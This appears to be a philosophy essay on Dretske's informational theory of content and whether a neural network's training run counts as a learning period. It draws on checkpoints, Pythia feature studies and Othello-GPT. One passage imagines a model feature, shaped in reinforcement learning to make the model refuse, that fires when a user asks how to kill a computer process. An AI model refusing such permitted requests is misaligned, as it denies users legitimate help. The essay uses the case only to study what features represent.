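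One could say that learning lasts until the teacher has nothing left to correct. If the teacher explained about aeroplanes, the learning period then includes Saturday, and only the state as it was after the correction counts. But then the child did not yet have a state with the content *bird* on Saturday, and so could not have mistaken the aeroplane for a bird. The teacher would have corrected the use of a word, not a false belief. Dretske might accept this, though it is strange that nobody can make a mistake about birds before they have finished learning what birds are. Cohen adds that no answer can define the learning period as the time a state needs to acquire its content, because the learning period was supposed to explain what it is for the state to have that content.

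Fodor also complained that the theory does not allow for errors by unlearned states. If a newly hatched chick crouches when a hawk-shaped piece of paper passes overhead, its state should count as mistaken even though the chick has had no training. Slater (1990) recounts Dretske's reply in *Naturalizing Semantics*: for an innate concept, we should ask what information natural selection designed the structure to carry. This meets the complaint by putting natural selection in place of learning, but selection has no obvious end point either.

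### The fox that came too late

Fodor regarded these complaints as preliminary, because he thought even an ideal learning period with a definite end would not let Dretske explain error. His argument uses two kinds of situation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with dogs and foxes. A student learns without mistakes to enter a certain state in response to dogs, and the training ends. Immediately afterwards, a fox activates the state. We want to say that the student has mistaken a fox for a dog. But if the fox had come by just before the training ended, it would have activated the state then too. Training therefore produced a state that responds to both dogs and foxes, even though no fox appeared during it. On this account, the state's content is *dog or fox*, and the student made no mistake.

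Dretske cannot easily reply that only the animals the student met should count, because the lawful connection he required must also hold in cases that did not occur, as in his example of the plastic spheres. Fodor also cites a case in which Dretske himself counted something absent from the learning. On an imaginary planet with two liquids, H₂O and a different substance that philosophers call XYZ, someone learns the concept of water only from samples of XYZ. According to Dretske, this person's belief that something is water is the belief that it is either H₂O or XYZ. Since he counted H₂O here, he needs a reason not to count the absent fox.

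One relevant difference between dogs and foxes is that the teacher would have corrected a response to a fox. Fodor considered this reply and thought that neither he nor Dretske should accept it. Dretske would have to give up the principle that a state's correlations with the world determine its content, since the teacher's intentions would now determine it. The theory would also become circular, because an intention already has content. Another weakness is that a teacher who also takes foxes for dogs would not correct the student, who would then acquire *dog or fox* from a teacher who meant to teach *dog*.

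Fodor later proposed a theory without a learning period. In his theory, a state means *dog* if foxes activate it only because dogs do, and not the other way round.

### Learning from imperfect signals

In the second step, the signals carry the information that something is a bird only if the probability that it is one, given those signals, is 1. Buckner cites Godfrey-Smith's *Indication and adaptation* (1992) and Slater, among others, for the objection that learning almost never meets this condition. Learners make mistakes while they learn, and they settle for imperfect signals when better ones would take too much effort to get. In the wild, they also lack the careful teacher Dretske describes, and some of the animals around them try to deceive them.

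Perfect correlation is also not enough for learning. In a version of Rescorla's experiments that Slater describes, the probability of a shock given the tone was 1, but some of the rats also received shocks without the tone. Those rats did not learn to fear the tone, even though by Dretske's definition it carried the information that a shock was coming. This suggests that a theory of content based on learning should compare probabilities rather than require certainty.

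Cohen reports a further problem from the philosopher Barry Loewer, which would remain even if the correlation were perfect. A child can learn from picture books that "aardvark" means aardvarks, not pictures of them, even though every signal in the learning period carried information about pictures. Dretske's xerox principle implies that a photograph also carries information about the animal in it, but his rule selects the most specific information. That something is a photograph of an aardvark guarantees that there was an aardvark, but not the reverse, so the rule selects the photograph. A child who later used the word for an aardvark in a zoo would then be making an error.

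### Magnetic bacteria and several routes

Dretske returned to the problem in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation". Slater reads it as a continuation of the 1981 theory that makes explicit the functions that were implicit before. A state misrepresents when it fails to indicate what it is supposed to indicate. Dretske also relaxed the standard of indication, so that a regularity that holds only locally and for the time being, like the one between doorbells and visitors, is enough. A watch can be wrong about the time because people designed it to tell the time, but Dretske wanted functions that don't depend on a designer or user.

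The bacteria whose magnets lead them to water with little oxygen seem to have such functions. If someone moves a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnet guides it up towards oxygen-rich water, which can kill it. Whether the magnet is then misrepresenting something depends on what its function is to indicate, and biology does not clearly settle that. Lecture notes from the University of Houston list several things that go with the magnet's orientation, including the earth's magnetic field, the downward direction and the direction of oxygen-free water, and suggest that biological function picks out the last. But the magnet helped the bacterium's ancestors by following the field, which led them to suitable water. We can therefore say that its function is to indicate the field, in which case the magnet works properly in the south and the bacterium is just unlucky in its surroundings.

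Dretske responded by asking what a creature would need for the more modest description to be false. Take an animal that detects a predator only by its smell. Its inner state correlates with the smell as well as with the predator, so we can always say that it represents the smell. Suppose the same state is also active when the animal sees the predator's outline. The predator is present every time, but the smell and the outline are not, so *predator* looks like the better answer. A critic can still say that the state means *smell or outline*. Dretske therefore also required that the animal be able to learn new signs of the predator, such as a footprint or the alarm call of another species. The list of signs is then open, and the predator is the only thing that the state indicates consistently over time.

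Loewer replied in *From Information to Intentionality* (1987) that learning ends at death. Each animal learns only so many signs in its life, so there is a complete list of them, and one can say that the state meant *any of these* all along. Such a list does exist, but Dretske could answer that it leaves out signs the animal would have learned if it had lived longer or elsewhere. Cases that did not occur, which counted against him in the fox example, support his view here. He could also say that the items on the list have nothing in common except that each went with predators, which is why the animal learned them.

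Even if this answer succeeds, it settles only how far along the chain of causes the content lies. It gives a reason to prefer the predator to its smell, but no reason to prefer *predator* to *predator or anything that looks, smells and sounds like one*, so the fox is still a problem. Slater concluded that Dretske's essay had shown at most that misrepresentation by a purely physical system is logically possible, not that it is possible under the laws of nature.

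### Recruitment

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske located the source of content more precisely. Suppose a dog runs to the front door whenever it hears a particular car. The sound activates an inner state, which makes the dog run. Dretske called this state the triggering cause of the behaviour. In the past, when the state was active, the dog's owner was about to arrive, and the owner brought food. Dretske called such a past relation the structuring cause, because it explains why the state leads to running and not to something else. Learning by reward had recruited the state to control the dog's behaviour because the state indicated the owner's arrival. According to Dretske, the state thereby acquired the function of indicating that arrival, which is its content. If a neighbour buys the same model of car, the dog runs to the door and its state misrepresents the neighbour's arrival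 as the owner's.

A function allows for this kind of error, as it did for the fuel gauge with the stuck needle. Recruitment also gives Dretske a better reply to Fodor than the teacher did. If the neighbour's car had come by during learning, no food would have followed, and this would have weakened the connection between the sound and the running. This difference between the two cars does not depend on anyone's intentions, so the dog can learn without a teacher as long as food comes with one arrival and not with the other. But many things a child learns have no such consequences. For example, calling a fox a dog does no harm unless a person objects.

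Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that Dretske's account has difficulty at this step because a system needs a suitable causal organisation before learning can give one of its states the function of responding to an indicator. This objection applies to the account as an explanation of how representation first arises. It leaves open whether the circumstances of recruitment determine what a state represents in a system that can already learn.

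Dretske's account still has to identify the one condition that the state was recruited to indicate. The dog's state correlated with its owner's arrival, but also with food and the sound of a certain engine. Godfrey-Smith concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to produce representation, though he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

### Prinz and the first cause

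The philosopher Jesse Prinz kept the idea that content comes from a concept's early history, but replaced the learning period with a single event. As Artiga (2012) states the proposal in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, a concept means X if both X's would cause it in every nearby possible situation where the person has the concept, and an X was its "incipient cause", the thing that first gave rise to it.

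This proposal handles the fox that appears late. Foxes may satisfy the first condition, since they would activate the student's state, but no fox played any part in the state's origin. So the state means *dog*, and we don't have to decide when the training ended or what the teacher would have done.

Prinz's theory makes one early encounter matter more than everything that follows. Artiga imagines someone whose first specimen was a caiman, and who has used the same concept for crocodiles ever since. On Prinz's theory the concept means *caiman*, so a lifetime of thoughts about crocodiles has been false. Prinz's answer is that the person now has a different concept, which a crocodile originated. Artiga asks when the new concept began. If it began with the first crocodile, the person made no mistake then, and by the same reasoning nobody ever misapplies a concept. If it began after many crocodiles,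 the person must have been wrong about one crocodile and right about the next. It seems more plausible that the meaning shifted gradually, but a theory based on a first cause can't allow that. Prinz avoids having to say when learning ends, but has a similar problem saying when a concept begins.

The first cause also falls under several descriptions. The first monarch butterfly a person sees is a monarch, a butterfly and an insect, and it produces a certain pattern on the retina. Prinz proposes excluding mere appearances by asking whether the same creatures would still cause the concept if they looked different. If so, the concept refers to a kind of thing rather than an appearance. Artiga replies that monarchs, butterflies and insects are all kinds, so the test doesn't determine which of them the concept refers to. If the first specimen was a different butterfly that resembled a monarch,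 the concept would mean that kind of butterfly.

### Buckner's dilemma

Buckner presents these difficulties as a dilemma for Dretske's theory over how strictly to define indication. On a strict reading, a state indicates only what was present every time it was active during recruitment (a probability of 1). This narrows down the content, but the state can then be wrong only when something activates it outside the environment in which it acquired that content. The strict reading also unrealistically assumes perfect correlations and a definite end to learning. On a loose reading, a probability below 1 is enough. The state can then be wrong even during learning, but it indicates many conditions to different degrees, and nothing yet determines which of them is its content.

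Buckner's example is a bird whose inner state makes it catch and eat something. During learning the state indicated houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, each to a different degree. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the state was active 100 times, always for a small dark moving speck. The speck was edible 95 times, a fly 90 times and a housefly 60 times.

| Candidate content | Times present when the state was active | Probability, given activity |
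|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving speck | 100 | 1 |
| Prey | 95 | 0.95 |
| Fly | 90 | 0.90 |
| Housefly | 60 | 0.60 |

The strict reading leaves only *speck*. If someone then flicks a crumb of soil past the bird and it snaps, its state is correct even though the effort is wasted, because the crumb is a small dark moving speck. On the loose reading the snap can be an error, but any of the other three candidates would make it one. If we choose the condition with the highest probability, we get *speck* again. If we choose the one that best explains why the bird kept snapping, we get *prey*, because the reward came on exactly those 95 occasions. But then the state the same bird uses to find worms would presumably mean *prey* as well, and we could not say that one state is about flies and the other about worms.

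Some philosophers think the loose side of the dilemma is less troubling. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) note that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content need only be positively correlated with it. They also identify circumstances in which natural selection will lead organisms to form a belief with the content *X* and not *X or Y*. They treat hypotheses about meaning as statistical models with adjustable parameters, so they can compare them using the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each parameter. This approach gives reasons for choosing between contents without demanding certainty, but the answer then depends on the circumstances of selection, and one still has to say which circumstances those are.

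The same dilemma would arise if present conditions fixed the content, because the insects that the bird meets today are also specks, prey and flies. It therefore gives no reason to prefer present conditions to those of learning. Dretske argued for looking to the learner's past because the state acquired its control over behaviour then, but he had no account of which feature of that past the state represents. Buckner thinks the past cannot settle this, and looks instead to the errors that the learner would go on to detect and correct.

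## Is a network's training run a learning period?

Training an image classifier resembles Dretske's story of the child and the birds. People label photographs of cows and other things, and training adjusts the weights until some unit is active for cows, or for grass. The developers then freeze the weights and release the network. The first dog on a lawn it is shown after that corresponds to the first aeroplane in the story. Researchers can watch the step that Dretske called a miracle as it happens in a network, stop it halfway and repeat it with different examples.

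Language models start learning without labels. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a program gives the network the start of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the passage is the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* without its last word, training raises the probability of "way". The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to act as the teacher.

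*Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) develops a theory of content for simple trained networks on which what a state represents depends partly on the circumstances in which it developed. Shea considered loosening this link, but thought there would then be less reason to ascribe content to the network at all.

### When does training end?

Fodor's first objection was that human learning has no definite end. A network's training does, because its weights change in a finite series of numbered steps. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed two openly available language models from the Pythia family, whose training ended at step 143,000. Whatever accompanied a feature's activity up to that step belongs to learning, and everything later belongs to use.

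The date on which training ends is exact, but it can be arbitrary. Developers may stop because the money has run out or because the results have stopped improving. The unit in the classifier may then be like the child who sees an aeroplane on Saturday. If the first empty lawn would have come one step after training stopped, the unit indicates cows as well as grass, but with a slightly larger budget it would have indicated only grass.

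Developers also usually train a language model in several stages. They first train it to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then often use reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score the outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that learning from right answers and learning from rewards both meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both teach a system to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to, which makes it more like the case of the dog that runs to the door because food follows. So any of the stages could be the learning period.

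A feature's content can depend on which stage of training we count as the learning period. Imagine a feature that is active on requests that sound dangerous. Text prediction kept it because it helped predict the warnings that often follow such requests in ordinary writing, and reinforcement learning kept it because it helped the model refuse requests that the raters wanted refused. The feature is then active when a user asks how to kill a process on a computer. If text prediction was the learning period, the content may be *sounds dangerous*, and the activation is correct. If it was reinforcement learning, the content may be *should be refused*, and the activation is an error.

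Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with organs whose use has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a penguin's flippers, which are no longer for flying, although natural selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for that. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines an item's function. For a network, this view would suggest that the last stage of training determines a feature's function. It works less well for a feature that the last stage hardly affected, such as one for the grammar of a language that none of the raters used.

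The philosopher Justin Garson allows an item to have conflicting functions. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), he mentions the brain's reward system, which evolved to pursue things like food and sex but may acquire through learning the function of pursuing cocaine instead. On this view, the feature for dangerous requests has two functions, and its activation is correct by one and wrong by the other. That may be right, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to give the feature a single label.

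Frozen weights also weaken Dretske's argument about the predator and its smell, which relied on the animal's ability to keep learning new signs. Loewer objected that this learning ends at death. A network's learning ends when its weights freeze, which may be years before people stop using it. Language models partly avoid this problem because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, they can pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt without any change in their weights. The image classifier can't do this.

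### Errors during training, and who chooses the labels

Dretske's strict definition allows no errors during learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Fodor doubted that learning meets this requirement often enough, and networks give little reason to disagree with him.

In text prediction, training reduces a measure of error called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Stecher and colleagues report a loss of about 2.9 for the smaller Pythia model at the end of training, on text it had not seen, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.055. Much of this error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every next word of a text, and a poor model could still contain some perfect features. But the features researchers have examined are often imperfect. For example,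 the "references to coffee" feature is active on "coffin". If we loosen the definition to allow for this, we face Buckner's dilemma again, because the feature then indicates many things to different degrees.

Fodor's complaint about relying on the teacher's intentions seems to apply to the people who label photographs as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that explains how content arises in the first place needs a selection process that does not depend on anyone's intentions. But an intention can help cause a process without making its result what it is. Garson holds that selection can involve minds, as when animals choose mates, while the resulting function still depends only on the history of selection. Training adjusts the weights according to the label in the file, whether a biologist chose it carefully or a student guessed. Also, someone who only wants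 to know what a classifier's feature represents does not have to explain how content could arise in a world without minds.

A further condition is harder for a frozen network to meet. Wu holds that a system represents in the full sense only if its own organisation registers its failures as failures, and an outside observer's judgement is not enough. During training the loss registers every wrong output, although the program that computes it is arguably not part of the network. After training there is no such program, and only the user can notice that the animal on the lawn is a dog.

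### How gradient descent changes a weight

Training adjusts the weights in small steps through gradient descent, which *The New Associationism* (2026) describes as a general way of fitting a model to data. In a network with many layers, the backpropagation algorithm computes how each weight affects the loss, for all the weights at once.

A very small classifier shows what this does to cows and grass. It has two inputs, g for the strength of the grass in a photograph and c for the strength of a cow's shape, and its output is the probability of a cow:

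p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁g + w₂c + b))

Let y be 1 if the label is "cow" and 0 if it is not. With the usual loss for this kind of classifier, and a step size of 0.1, each weight changes by

0.1 × (y − p) × input

and b changes by 0.1 × (y − p). All three start at 0. The first photograph shows a cow on grass. The grass fills most of the picture, so g is 3 and c is 1. The classifier gives a probability of 0.5, the label is 1, and so w₁ rises to 0.15 and w₂ to 0.05. When the same photograph comes up again, the grass adds 0.45 to the total and the cow only 0.05.

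The weight for grass, w₁, is larger than the weight for the cow's shape, w₂, because the grass signal was stronger. As long as every photograph shows both cow and grass in these strengths or neither of them, w₁ stays three times as large as w₂, however many photographs the program uses. If the second photograph instead shows an empty lawn labelled "not cow", the classifier gives it a 0.62 probability of being a cow, which is too high, and w₁ falls from 0.15 to about −0.04. w₂ does not change, because its input was 0. One photograph is enough to cancel the weight for grass only because training has hardly begun, and after thousands of cows on grass it would take more.

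For a unit inside a larger network, the change in an incoming weight also depends on how much the unit's activity affects the loss. If the unit has no influence on the output, its incoming weights don't change. A unit's outgoing connections grow stronger when the unit is active and more influence from it would have reduced the loss. This is close to Dretske's recruitment. But the dog's state already indicated the sound of the car before learning connected it to running. Gradient descent changes what a unit responds to and what it does at the same time, so learning need not recruit a unit that was already an indicator.

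### Running Fodor's fox as an experiment

We can only suppose, as Fodor did, that a fox would have activated a student's dog state just before training ended. But developers often save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can load a late checkpoint, give it a photograph of a fox and see whether the supposed dog feature is active.

A researcher can also test whether further training would have corrected the response. The researcher makes two copies of the checkpoint and continues training one on the original photographs. The other copy gets the same photographs in the same order, plus photographs of foxes labeled "fox". The researcher then compares the feature's activity in the two copies on new pictures of dogs and foxes. The copy trained without foxes is a control, because features can change during training anyway.

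With further training, the feature might stop responding to foxes but still respond to dogs. That would be a reason to call the response to foxes an error, and the reason wouldn't depend on when the developers happened to stop training. Alternatively, the feature might keep responding to foxes while later layers learn to use other features to tell the two animals apart. The output would then be right, and it would be more natural to say that the feature represents something like *dog-like animal* and that the fault lay in the later layers. The feature might also split into several features, and it may then be unclear which of them to compare with the original.

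Even the first result would not refute Fodor. He could say that the feature meant *dog or fox* until the new photographs changed its content. The experiment shows how the feature would have developed, but we need a further principle, such as Buckner's, to infer what it represented beforehand.

The result also depends on the labels the researcher gives the new photographs. Suppose someone adds pictures of spaniels with the label "not dog". With enough of them, the feature would probably stop responding to spaniels, but nobody would conclude that it had always meant *dog other than a spaniel*. We can exclude this case by requiring that the new labels agree with the old ones, since the original photographs included spaniels with the label "dog". But the original photographs included no foxes, so labelling foxes as dogs also agrees with the old labels. Choosing the labelling that changes the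 network least doesn't help either. The feature already responds to foxes, so this rule would always favour *dog or fox*.

A researcher does not have to write labels for a language model, because the next words in the text are used to correct its predictions. To test the coffee feature, one could continue training on passages about funerals and see whether the feature stays active on "coffin". The researcher would still choose the passages, but could take them from the same sources as the original training text, which would weaken the objection that the choice builds in the answer. I would expect the feature to stay active on "coffin" if it responds to the letters "coff", because recognising the start of a word is useful for both topics.

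### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Many philosophers hold that an item's function is what past selection favoured it for. In Garson's example, if striped zebras left more offspring because their stripes deterred biting flies, then deterring flies is a function of the stripes. On this view, a feature has the function of indicating cows only if something in training counts as selection.

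Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection. Traits that help an organism survive and reproduce are more likely to persist, and so are arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error. They grant that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves the weights directly towards a lower loss. But they think this makes no difference, because in both cases optimisation sets a goal and we can distinguish between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

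It is difficult to describe training as selection because a training run has only one set of weights, with no competing sets to eliminate. One contributor to *optimisation selective versus predictive*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that gradient descent selects among all the possible small steps from the current weights. But the steps it does not take never existed, whereas natural selection eliminated zebras without stripes that did exist.

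It is also doubtful that optimisation is enough to give something a function. *The New Associationism* points out that gradient descent can fit an ordinary regression line. A formula gives the same line in one calculation. If only gradient descent gives the slope a function, then two identical lines differ in whether their slopes have one. Goldstein and Levinstein could say that both slopes have a function because both methods minimise an error. But then the function comes from the goal a person chose, not from selection.

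A defender of selection could accept that identical lines differ in this way. A more dramatic version of the case is the swampman, an imaginary being that forms by chance with the same body as a living person but has no past. Shea answers such objections by asking why we ascribe content to anything, and considers three possible reasons. Two support a role for history, and the third is compatible with it.

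Garson's theory suggests a better candidate for what is selected. He rejects the traditional requirement that selected items reproduce. On his view, a function can also come from differential retention, in which one item lasts longer than others because of something it does. Brain cells do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of their connections, and an infant keeps using the kind of cry that brings its father.

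Garson's critics replied that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet withstanding the waves is not the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first answered that the rocks do not affect one another's survival. The critics then pointed to rocks that do, such as those grinding against each other in a tumbler. So he now requires that the items belong to a population whose members are of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using common resources. Animals drinking from a small pool meet this condition because each leaves less water for the others, whereas rocks in a tumbler use no common resource.

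Features might also meet Garson's condition of competition, with the remaining error as the resource they compete for. In the small classifier above, every change in a weight is proportional to y − p. When the classifier gives a cow a probability of 0.5, this factor is 0.5. Once a grass feature has raised the probability to 0.98, the factor is 0.02, and a feature for the shape of cows then gets one twenty-fifth of the change it would otherwise have had. The grass feature has reduced the error that the other feature needed in order to grow. Garson did not develop his definition for networks, but this looks to me like competition in his sense. Features would then be the things selected, and the selection would happen within a single set of weights.

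Selection would still not determine what the retained feature represents. Training kept the grass feature because its activity correlated with the label "cow", and this holds whether we describe the feature as indicating grass or as indicating cows imperfectly. Buckner faced the same problem with the fly-catching bird.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) reports a different doubt, raised by Hurshman (2024). He argues that the parts of opaque networks do not get functions from their engineers' intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. Selection requires no such beliefs, so this argument does not count against it and, if anything, makes it more attractive as a source of functions for features. The paper itself objects to selection on the grounds that networks are artefacts and that researchers usually want to explain how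 well a model does its present job, whatever it learned to do in training. It would therefore derive functions from the purposes of the people who design and use a network.

### What forms in the first 1% of training

Researchers can measure whether some features outlast others. Stecher and colleagues examined Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights at seven checkpoints, from step 0, when the weights were still random, to step 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained new sparse autoencoders on four layers. They then matched features from one checkpoint to the next by correlating their activity over the same 20,000 positions in a sample of text, and accepted a match if the correlation was at least 0.5.

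They called a feature persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 such features and the larger had 49. Of these, 73% and 59%, respectively, were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, when the smaller model's loss was still above 5. In the smaller model, about a third had been weakly active at step 0, before any learning. This bears on Fodor's complaint about unlearned states, since some features seem to arise by chance from the random initial weights and then grow stronger in training.

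A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction and a rule for when it is active. The direction is what the feature adds to the layer's activity, so it determines the feature's effect on later layers. The features' patterns of activity were close to their final form by step 1,000, but their directions kept changing throughout training. When the researchers gave the smaller model's persistent features their directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, compared with 0.90 when they removed those features.

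This suggests there may be two learning periods. In Dretske's 1981 theory, a state's content depends on the information it carries while it forms, which for these features would be the first 1% of training. In his later theory, the state must also gain control over behaviour because of what it indicates, and these features gained most of their eventual influence later. If the training examples changed between the two periods, the same feature could have different contents under the two theories.

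The study also found that, in the smaller model, 43% of the features with the broadest activity at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest. Stecher and colleagues suggest that broad features receive more correction because they are active in more contexts. If this is right, it is a problem for accounts that appeal to selected functions. The features would have lasted because they were active often, much as a rock lasts because it is hard, and their survival would not show that they were good at indicating anything.

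These numbers have limitations. A feature counted as present only if it was active at 100 or more of the 20,000 positions (0.5%), so a feature for something as specific as coffee would usually not have counted. The definition of persistence also excludes any feature that first appeared after step 40,000, which may make early formation look more common than it is. When the researchers required stability at all six checkpoints, the share present at step 1,000 rose to 100%, but the definition guarantees that figure.

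It is also unclear how much the persistent features have to do with concepts. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 were hard to interpret, and many of these responded to garbled characters or separators in web pages. Removing all 19 raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32, which responded to things like word endings and sentence openings, had no measurable effect.

The results were similar with different random starting weights, and the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%. But both models are tiny by current standards, and they learned from the same collection of text, from which the researchers also took their sample. Two features can match almost perfectly over such a sample and still respond differently to things that are rare in it, and the fox test depends on such rare cases. To follow a dog feature between checkpoints, a researcher would have to include foxes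 in the sample used for matching.

Some changes came later in training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the smaller model's last layer fell from 612 to 39, while the whole model's loss kept improving. Anyone using the loss to date the end of learning would have missed this drop. Stecher and colleagues connect it to research on critical periods, early stretches of training when a disturbance does damage that later training cannot repair. The comparison seems strained to me, because the drop came more than halfway through training.

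Critical periods would still matter for the fox test. If a network is easier to change early in training, foxes introduced at step 1,000 may shape the feature while the same foxes introduced at step 140,000 leave it unchanged. If a late checkpoint then failed to learn the difference, that would show only that the foxes came too late. The researcher would need to run the test from several checkpoints, with the same number of foxes and the same step size each time, to see whether the result depends on when the foxes are introduced.

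## Does a feature indicate patterns in the training data or the world behind them?

In the fox test, a researcher shows the network photographs of foxes, because an image classifier receives only photographs. A language model is further removed from foxes, since it learns from what people have written about them. Its features may therefore correlate both with patterns in the writing and with the things people wrote about, and it is unclear which they represent.

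Suppose a town elects a mayor called Ortiz. A reporter attends the count and writes an article, which a company copies from the newspaper's website into its training data. After training, researchers find a feature that is active when a passage mentions the town's mayor and that makes "Ortiz" more probable as the next word. The chain from the event to the feature is:

election → reporter's belief → article → training data → weights → feature

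The feature might represent that Ortiz is the mayor, that people believe this, that they write it, or only that certain words tend to follow one another. The election is a more distant cause of the feature's activation than the cow was in the image classifier, where the cow in a new photograph helps cause the activation. When someone types a question about the mayor, the question causes the activation, and the election contributes only through the weights.

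### Copying with mistakes

By Dretske's copying principle, the feature carries the information that Ortiz won only if every link in the chain preserves it with certainty. Reporters make mistakes, so neither the article nor the feature carries that information. Even if they never did, Dretske's rule of choosing the most specific information would select the article and not the victory, just as it selected the photograph of the aardvark. Either way, on the strict theory the feature's content is about the text.

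If information comes in degrees, the election itself could again be what the feature indicates. If three reporters each name the right winner 90% of the time and work independently, the probability that at least two of them are right is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 0.97. A collection of text can therefore be more reliable than any article in it. But if all three reporters rewrote the same press release, the probability is still 0.9. When most writers repeat a mistake, a model predicts their text best by repeating it too.

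Words are also poor evidence that the things they name are present. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) points out that people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. Someone who writes "coconut" usually has no coconut in front of them. The word is good evidence that the passage is about coconuts, but one can sort passages by topic from their vocabulary without knowing what a coconut is.

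The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment that Williams recounts. Two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replaces one of the people. Its replies are sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with any coconut. Bender and Koller thought that a model trained only on text was in the same position.

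Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that language models are models of their training text. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that they represent a class of appropriate writing that their makers construct. Both views concern whole models, and neither settles what a single feature represents, since a model of a newspaper archive could still have a part that stands for the mayor.

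### Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a paper they first circulated in 2023, argue that some features of language models are about the world. Their argument has four premises:

1. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain, and if a process of selection kept the state because it carried that information.
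2. People write about a world they perceive and act in, so a model that learns from their text has states that carry information about the world indirectly.
3. Training is a process of selection among a model's internal states.
4. In at least some models, training has kept certain states because they carry information about the world, and not only because they help to predict words.

They defend the second premise by arguing that people also depend on such chains. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have read or heard about it. They also note that the form of language often follows the world it describes, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists events in the order they happened. The premise needs only the weaker kind of information, which survives unreliable links.

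The third premise depends on whether gradient descent counts as selection. The fourth is the most contentious, because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next word, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting words can serve a further function, such as giving true answers.

Their stronger argument is about fine-tuning. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and prefer the more truthful one, and training that makes the preferred answers more probable. Two answers about the mayor may be equally fluent and differ only in the name, so the judges' preference depends on who the mayor is. If a state helps the model name the right person, training keeps it for that reason. This is compatible with the model giving false answers, because the argument concerns what the state is for, not how well it works.

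The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether a language model has content, since the models are impressive without the procedure. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that they are not trying to explain why the models are impressive. Simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system could produce impressive output without having such states.

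Their view has a strange consequence, which they accept. They imagine a network that has only learned to predict text but happens to have exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned one. The two networks respond identically to every input, but the states that get their content from fine-tuning have that content only in the fine-tuned network. If this is right, no experiment on a network alone can fully determine what its features represent, and a researcher would also need a record of its training.

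### A network that plays Othello

The weaker case rests on text prediction alone. Each situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation takes fewer weights than memorising the descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training therefore tends to produce states that track the world, at least in limited domains with strict rules.

Their example is a network called Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses. The researchers trained the network only to predict the next move in transcripts of games, without giving it the rules or a board. Its activations nevertheless came to encode the position on the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activations for whether a square was empty, held a disc of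 the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's. When they altered the activations so that one of the opponent's discs was encoded as the player's own, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

This shows that the network uses the encoded position to make its predictions, but it doesn't show whether the features represent a board or a property of the transcript. Othello involves no chance, so the list of moves fixes the colour of every disc. Even by Dretske's strict standard, a state that indicates the list also indicates the position. If a computer generated the games, no physical board existed for the features to represent.

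The real board would differ from the one the transcript implies if the transcript contained mistakes. When a player places a disc on one square and the scribe writes down another, the later moves are legal on the real board, but some may be illegal on the implied one. If this happened often, a network would predict the later moves better by correcting for the scribe's mistakes, so training would favour representing the real position over the recorded one. Something similar could happen with news. Early reports of an election may conflict, but later articles mostly name whoever took office, so information about the actual winner helps to predict those articles. An unreliable link between the world and the text prevents a feature from indicating the world by Dretske's strict standard, but it can also lead training to favour features that track the world over features that track the text.

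In a 2026 summary for the Brains blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière remained cautious about this case, calling it most plausible for formally constrained domains. Evidence from ordinary language is harder to interpret. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues in which the arrangement of three language models' activations for colour words modestly matched the arrangement of the colours themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in other models along which activity followed the chronological order of the events a prompt mentioned.

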